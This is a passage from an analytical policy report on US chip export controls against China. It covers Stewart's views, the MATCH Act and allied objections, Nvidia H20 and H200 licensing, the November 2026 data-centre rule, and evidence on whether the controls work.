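Stewart has consistently opposed controls that restrict only American companies. *Foundational Fabs* rejected them in 2023, and she warned against them in her 2025 testimony. But she has become more willing to impose US rules on foreign competitors. Export Compliance Daily's account of the 2023 report mentions only incentives for allies. By June 2025 she was suggesting that the administration could consider compulsion, and in April 2026 she said the means for it had to exist.

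Her position may have changed less than it seems. She co-wrote the 2023 report with four other people, so its wording may not have been exactly her own, and she still puts cooperation first. That report also dealt with lower-level equipment, while her 2026 comments appeared in an article about DUV machines and AI chips. Compulsion is easier to justify for a few machines that China cannot replace than for tools that many companies make.

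### Objections from allies and toolmakers

The Dutch government mainly objects that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico's coverage. EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

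Supporters of the bill reply that voluntary agreement has left gaps. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the Senate version, says US restrictions are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". CNAS (2026) describes a coordination problem, in which no country wants to be first to give up the Chinese market. A common deadline would help, because no government would have to act alone.

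Sefcovic also said that European controls work and that there is no leakage. Yet NBC News reported that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell to some Chinese factories on US blacklists. Both can be true, because those sales may be legal under Dutch and Japanese rules. The disagreement is about how strict the rules should be, so better enforcement of the current ones would not settle it.

It is hard to predict whether a threat would produce an agreement. The Netherlands criticised US restrictions in 2023 but still introduced its own controls that year and has tightened them several times since, which suggests pressure can work. But Stewart also wanted to offer tariff relief, and 葉 reported that in December 2026 European governments were instead preparing for possible new US tariffs.

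The reports by 葉, Xinhua and Stan mention no objection from the Japanese government. But the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon have a lot at stake, because they would face the same pressure to comply as ASML.

China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉. Zeiss, ASML's German optics supplier, warned of a disproportionate burden on European companies and disruption to supply chains.

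ASML also argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own tools. CNAS agrees that US controls have intensified China's efforts, but says they have had limited success and that China still can't make advanced chips at scale. Jeff Koch of the research firm SemiAnalysis told NBC News that Chinese toolmakers are more than five years behind the leading Western companies. Stewart pointed out in the same article that China already intends to build a domestic chip industry.

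Her point only partly answers ASML's objection. China would keep trying to replace foreign tools whether or not the bill passed, but a ban could make it try harder and give Chinese toolmakers customers who had no foreign alternative. The case for a ban therefore depends on whether the years of delay outweigh the help to those toolmakers.

China might also retaliate. Koch called a ban on DUV machines "a pretty serious escalation" and expected a response. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add three chip export measures to the annual US defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

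### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill 36 to 8 on April 22, with one further amendment from Baumgartner, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Supporters now hope to pass it as part of the defence bill before the year-end recess.

On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach three export control bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Jim Banks has since said that the bill includes export control legislation from Ricketts, and he was still urging the Senate to pass it when IANS published *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control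 law now* (2026) on December 7.

The MATCH Act's final terms are uncertain. Recent press reports still cite a 150-day deadline for allies to comply, although the House committee's version allows 240 days. The administration's position is also unclear. According to 葉, a senior European official told reporters that when the EU raised its concerns, the White House said only that the bill was Congress's initiative. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the executive branch can now change the controls on its own, but the bill would write them into law. If it passes, a president would find the controls harder to relax.

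## Do the controls work?

Stewart thinks the controls are necessary, but she has not tried to measure how much they have slowed China. The evidence suggests that they have limited the AI chips China can buy, while giving Chinese companies more reason to replace American chips. Since 2025, Washington has several times changed what Nvidia may sell to China, which makes the controls' effect harder to isolate.

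### What Stewart claims

In her June 2025 testimony, Stewart called controls on advanced chips and equipment "essential" to holding back China's military modernisation. She made a weaker claim about the equipment controls she proposed, which she expected to delay China's expansion. She did not estimate the delay or compare Chinese AI chips with American ones. In April 2026 she told NBC News that China lacks "the technology and the knowledge" to make the most advanced chips, a remark that Silverado Policy Accelerator reproduces. China could lack both for reasons other than export controls.

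Silverado's summary of the October 2022 episode of Geopolitics Decanted calls the rules "crippling" and ranks them among the most important things the United States could have done to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Three people took part in the conversation, so neither claim is necessarily Stewart's. The summary also dates from the month the rules came out, before anyone could know their results.

### "Build, Protect, Promote"

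Stewart treats export controls as part of a wider plan she calls "Build, Protect, Promote". She argues that its three parts would achieve more together than one at a time.

Stewart would rely on tax credits to get more factories built. She cites an industry estimate that building a chip factory costs 37 to 50 percent more in the United States than in major chipmaking countries such as China. Under her plan, Congress would extend the existing credit by at least ten years and expand it to cover materials such as silicon carbide.

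Export controls would help protect those factories, along with two trade measures. Congress would revive a law that expired in 2013, which allowed tariffs when imports from China surged, and would let officials act before a surge. The government would also put tariffs on the foreign chips inside imported products, because direct chip imports from China are so small that a tariff on those alone would achieve little.

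To promote demand, Stewart would require importers to find out where the chips in their products come from, and would lower tariffs on products containing American chips. In her example, a $100 article contains $10 worth of US chips. Customs would deduct four times the value of the chips, or $40, and apply the tariff to the remaining $60. At a rate of 10 percent, the importer would pay $6 instead of $10.

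The size of the incentive depends on the tariff rate. Suppose the manufacturer could use Chinese chips costing $7 instead. The article would be worth $97, and a 10 percent tariff would add $9.70, bringing the total to $106.70, compared with $106 for the version with American chips. At a 5 percent tariff, the Chinese version would be cheaper, at $101.85 against $103. The bonus would therefore do little for products with low tariffs unless the multiplier were larger or the separate tariff on foreign chips made up the difference. Stewart says the government could adjust the multiplier.

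### Can China use its leverage against the controls?

Stewart warns that China could use foundational chips as leverage against the controls on advanced ones. She points to China's December 2024 ban on exporting certain metals to the United States, which she sees as a response to US chip and equipment controls. US intelligence agencies described the ban the same way in a March 2025 assessment that she quotes.

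The ban shows that Beijing will retaliate, but it did not make Washington drop its equipment controls. Later pressure may have worked better. Fortune (2025) reported in August that China was using its supply of rare earth metals to pressure the United States and its allies. Ray Wang, a chip researcher at the Futurum Group, told the magazine that Washington had first signalled it would license Nvidia's H20 chip as part of its trade truce with Beijing.

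The wish to keep that truce may also have weakened enforcement. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested in November 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

These cases support Stewart's view that economic pressure can weaken chip controls, but they are weaker evidence about foundational chips. She says China has cornered the refining of several metals but had somewhat more than 30 percent of the world's capacity for foundational chips in 2023. Chip customers could therefore find other suppliers more easily, at least for now. Buying fewer Chinese chips also would not reduce China's control over metals, and Stewart separately wants tax incentives for mining and refining in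 the United States and allied countries.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in spring 2025, then promised in July to license them. Nvidia announced the reversal four days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House, according to Rhodium Group, so lobbying may have contributed to it as well as the trade truce.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason, saying that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, so a ban would only reduce Nvidia's sales and encourage customers to buy from its foreign rivals (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In August Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China (OPB, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, 2025). In September the Chinese government decided to ban its companies from buying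 Nvidia products, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025).

Trump went further in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). A person familiar with the discussions said Trump had concluded that this carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025).

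BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with case-by-case review. The rule covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and chips of equal or lower performance. To qualify, exporters must make several certifications and identify any customers in countries of concern who will use the chips remotely (Mayer Brown, 2026). The government collects its 25 percent through an import tariff, which CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes as effectively an export fee.

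Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

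By August, limited numbers of H200 chips were reaching the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US had approved each company for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November it said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

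Stewart does not appear to have commented publicly on the H20 or H200 sales, and Silverado Policy Accelerator's list of its chip work includes nothing on them. Alperovitch has opposed selling advanced AI chips to China, in statements that are his alone. Silverado's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes him telling a House committee in April 2026 that giving China cutting-edge AI chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race". Discussing the H200 decision on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, he dismissed Nvidia's argument as "knowingly false".

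### Chip policy in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The November 2026 rule deals with chips that Chinese companies use by renting computing power abroad.

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of computing performance to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count as one. The units are the same as in the earlier chip rules, so the threshold equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800-unit limit, or fewer if the chips are more powerful. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

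The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-headquartered customers. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that BIS has lost some of its control over chip policy.

Congress may tighten the rules further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, ABC News reported.

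On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, but said the company had complied with the rules. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Its chairman, Tim Scott, objected to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

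### How far behind are Chinese AI chips?

The controls have clearly limited the quality of the chips that China can buy legally. Until the H200 decision, the H20 was the best chip available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which is itself weaker than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China's own chips had not closed this gap by January 2026, when CNAS judged the H200 "a significant step up" over what China could get at home.

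That judgement does not necessarily contradict Trump's reported view of Huawei, because Trump was comparing whole AI systems, which can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The number of chips China can make therefore matters as much as their quality.

In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said he sees signs that the controls are working and argued that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. McGuire served in the administration that wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

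Those rules also do not explain the whole gap. Losing TSMC as a supplier under the first Trump administration had already held back Huawei's efforts to build powerful AI chips, according to Semafor.

China's total computing capacity is harder to assess than the quality of its chips, because a full count must include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both weaken the controls, and figures for legal sales to China omit them.

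### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

The controls have cost American companies heavily. The restriction on the H20 chip would cost Nvidia $10.5 billion in revenue, according to Fortune's *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (2025), and the company announced a $4.5 billion loss on its inventory. By October 2025, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, was saying that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*.

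The controls were meant to keep advanced chips out of China, so lost sales do not show that they failed. Lost sales become a strategic problem if Chinese suppliers replace the American chips with something about as good. ITIF argues that the restrictions speed up China's rise by forcing customers who would have preferred American chips to buy Chinese ones. There is evidence of this shift in James's judgment that the H200s, which arrived in August 2026, came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had taken over the Chinese market.

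Huang went further in May 2026, saying that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was now exporting its technology (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). Nvidia would gain from looser rules, so Huang has a reason to play down what the controls achieve. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion that Chinese customers spent on Hopper products in one quarter that year.

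China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip also weakens ITIF's argument. Beijing turned the chip away after Washington had agreed to its sale, so American controls cannot be the only reason Chinese companies switch to domestic suppliers. Trump administration officials told Semafor that China's hints about limiting H200 imports showed it feared losing the incentive to build its own chips. If they are right, selling chips to China could slow its progress towards self-sufficiency, but only if Beijing lets enough of them in.

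The controls have probably sped up a shift that China wanted anyway. They have also left Chinese companies with worse chips in the meantime, and the case for the controls depends on how long that lasts.

### Why equipment imports do not settle the question

China's imports of chipmaking equipment were nearly five times as high in 2025 as in 2016, according to figures that Silverado Policy Accelerator gave NBC News. The controls never covered most of that equipment, so the rise doesn't prove that they have failed. Imports could have reached a record even if the rules had blocked every machine they covered.

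Stewart uses the import figures to argue for controls on more equipment and does not present them as a test of the existing controls. A fair test would measure how many working advanced chips Chinese factories produce and at what cost, and customs records contain neither figure.
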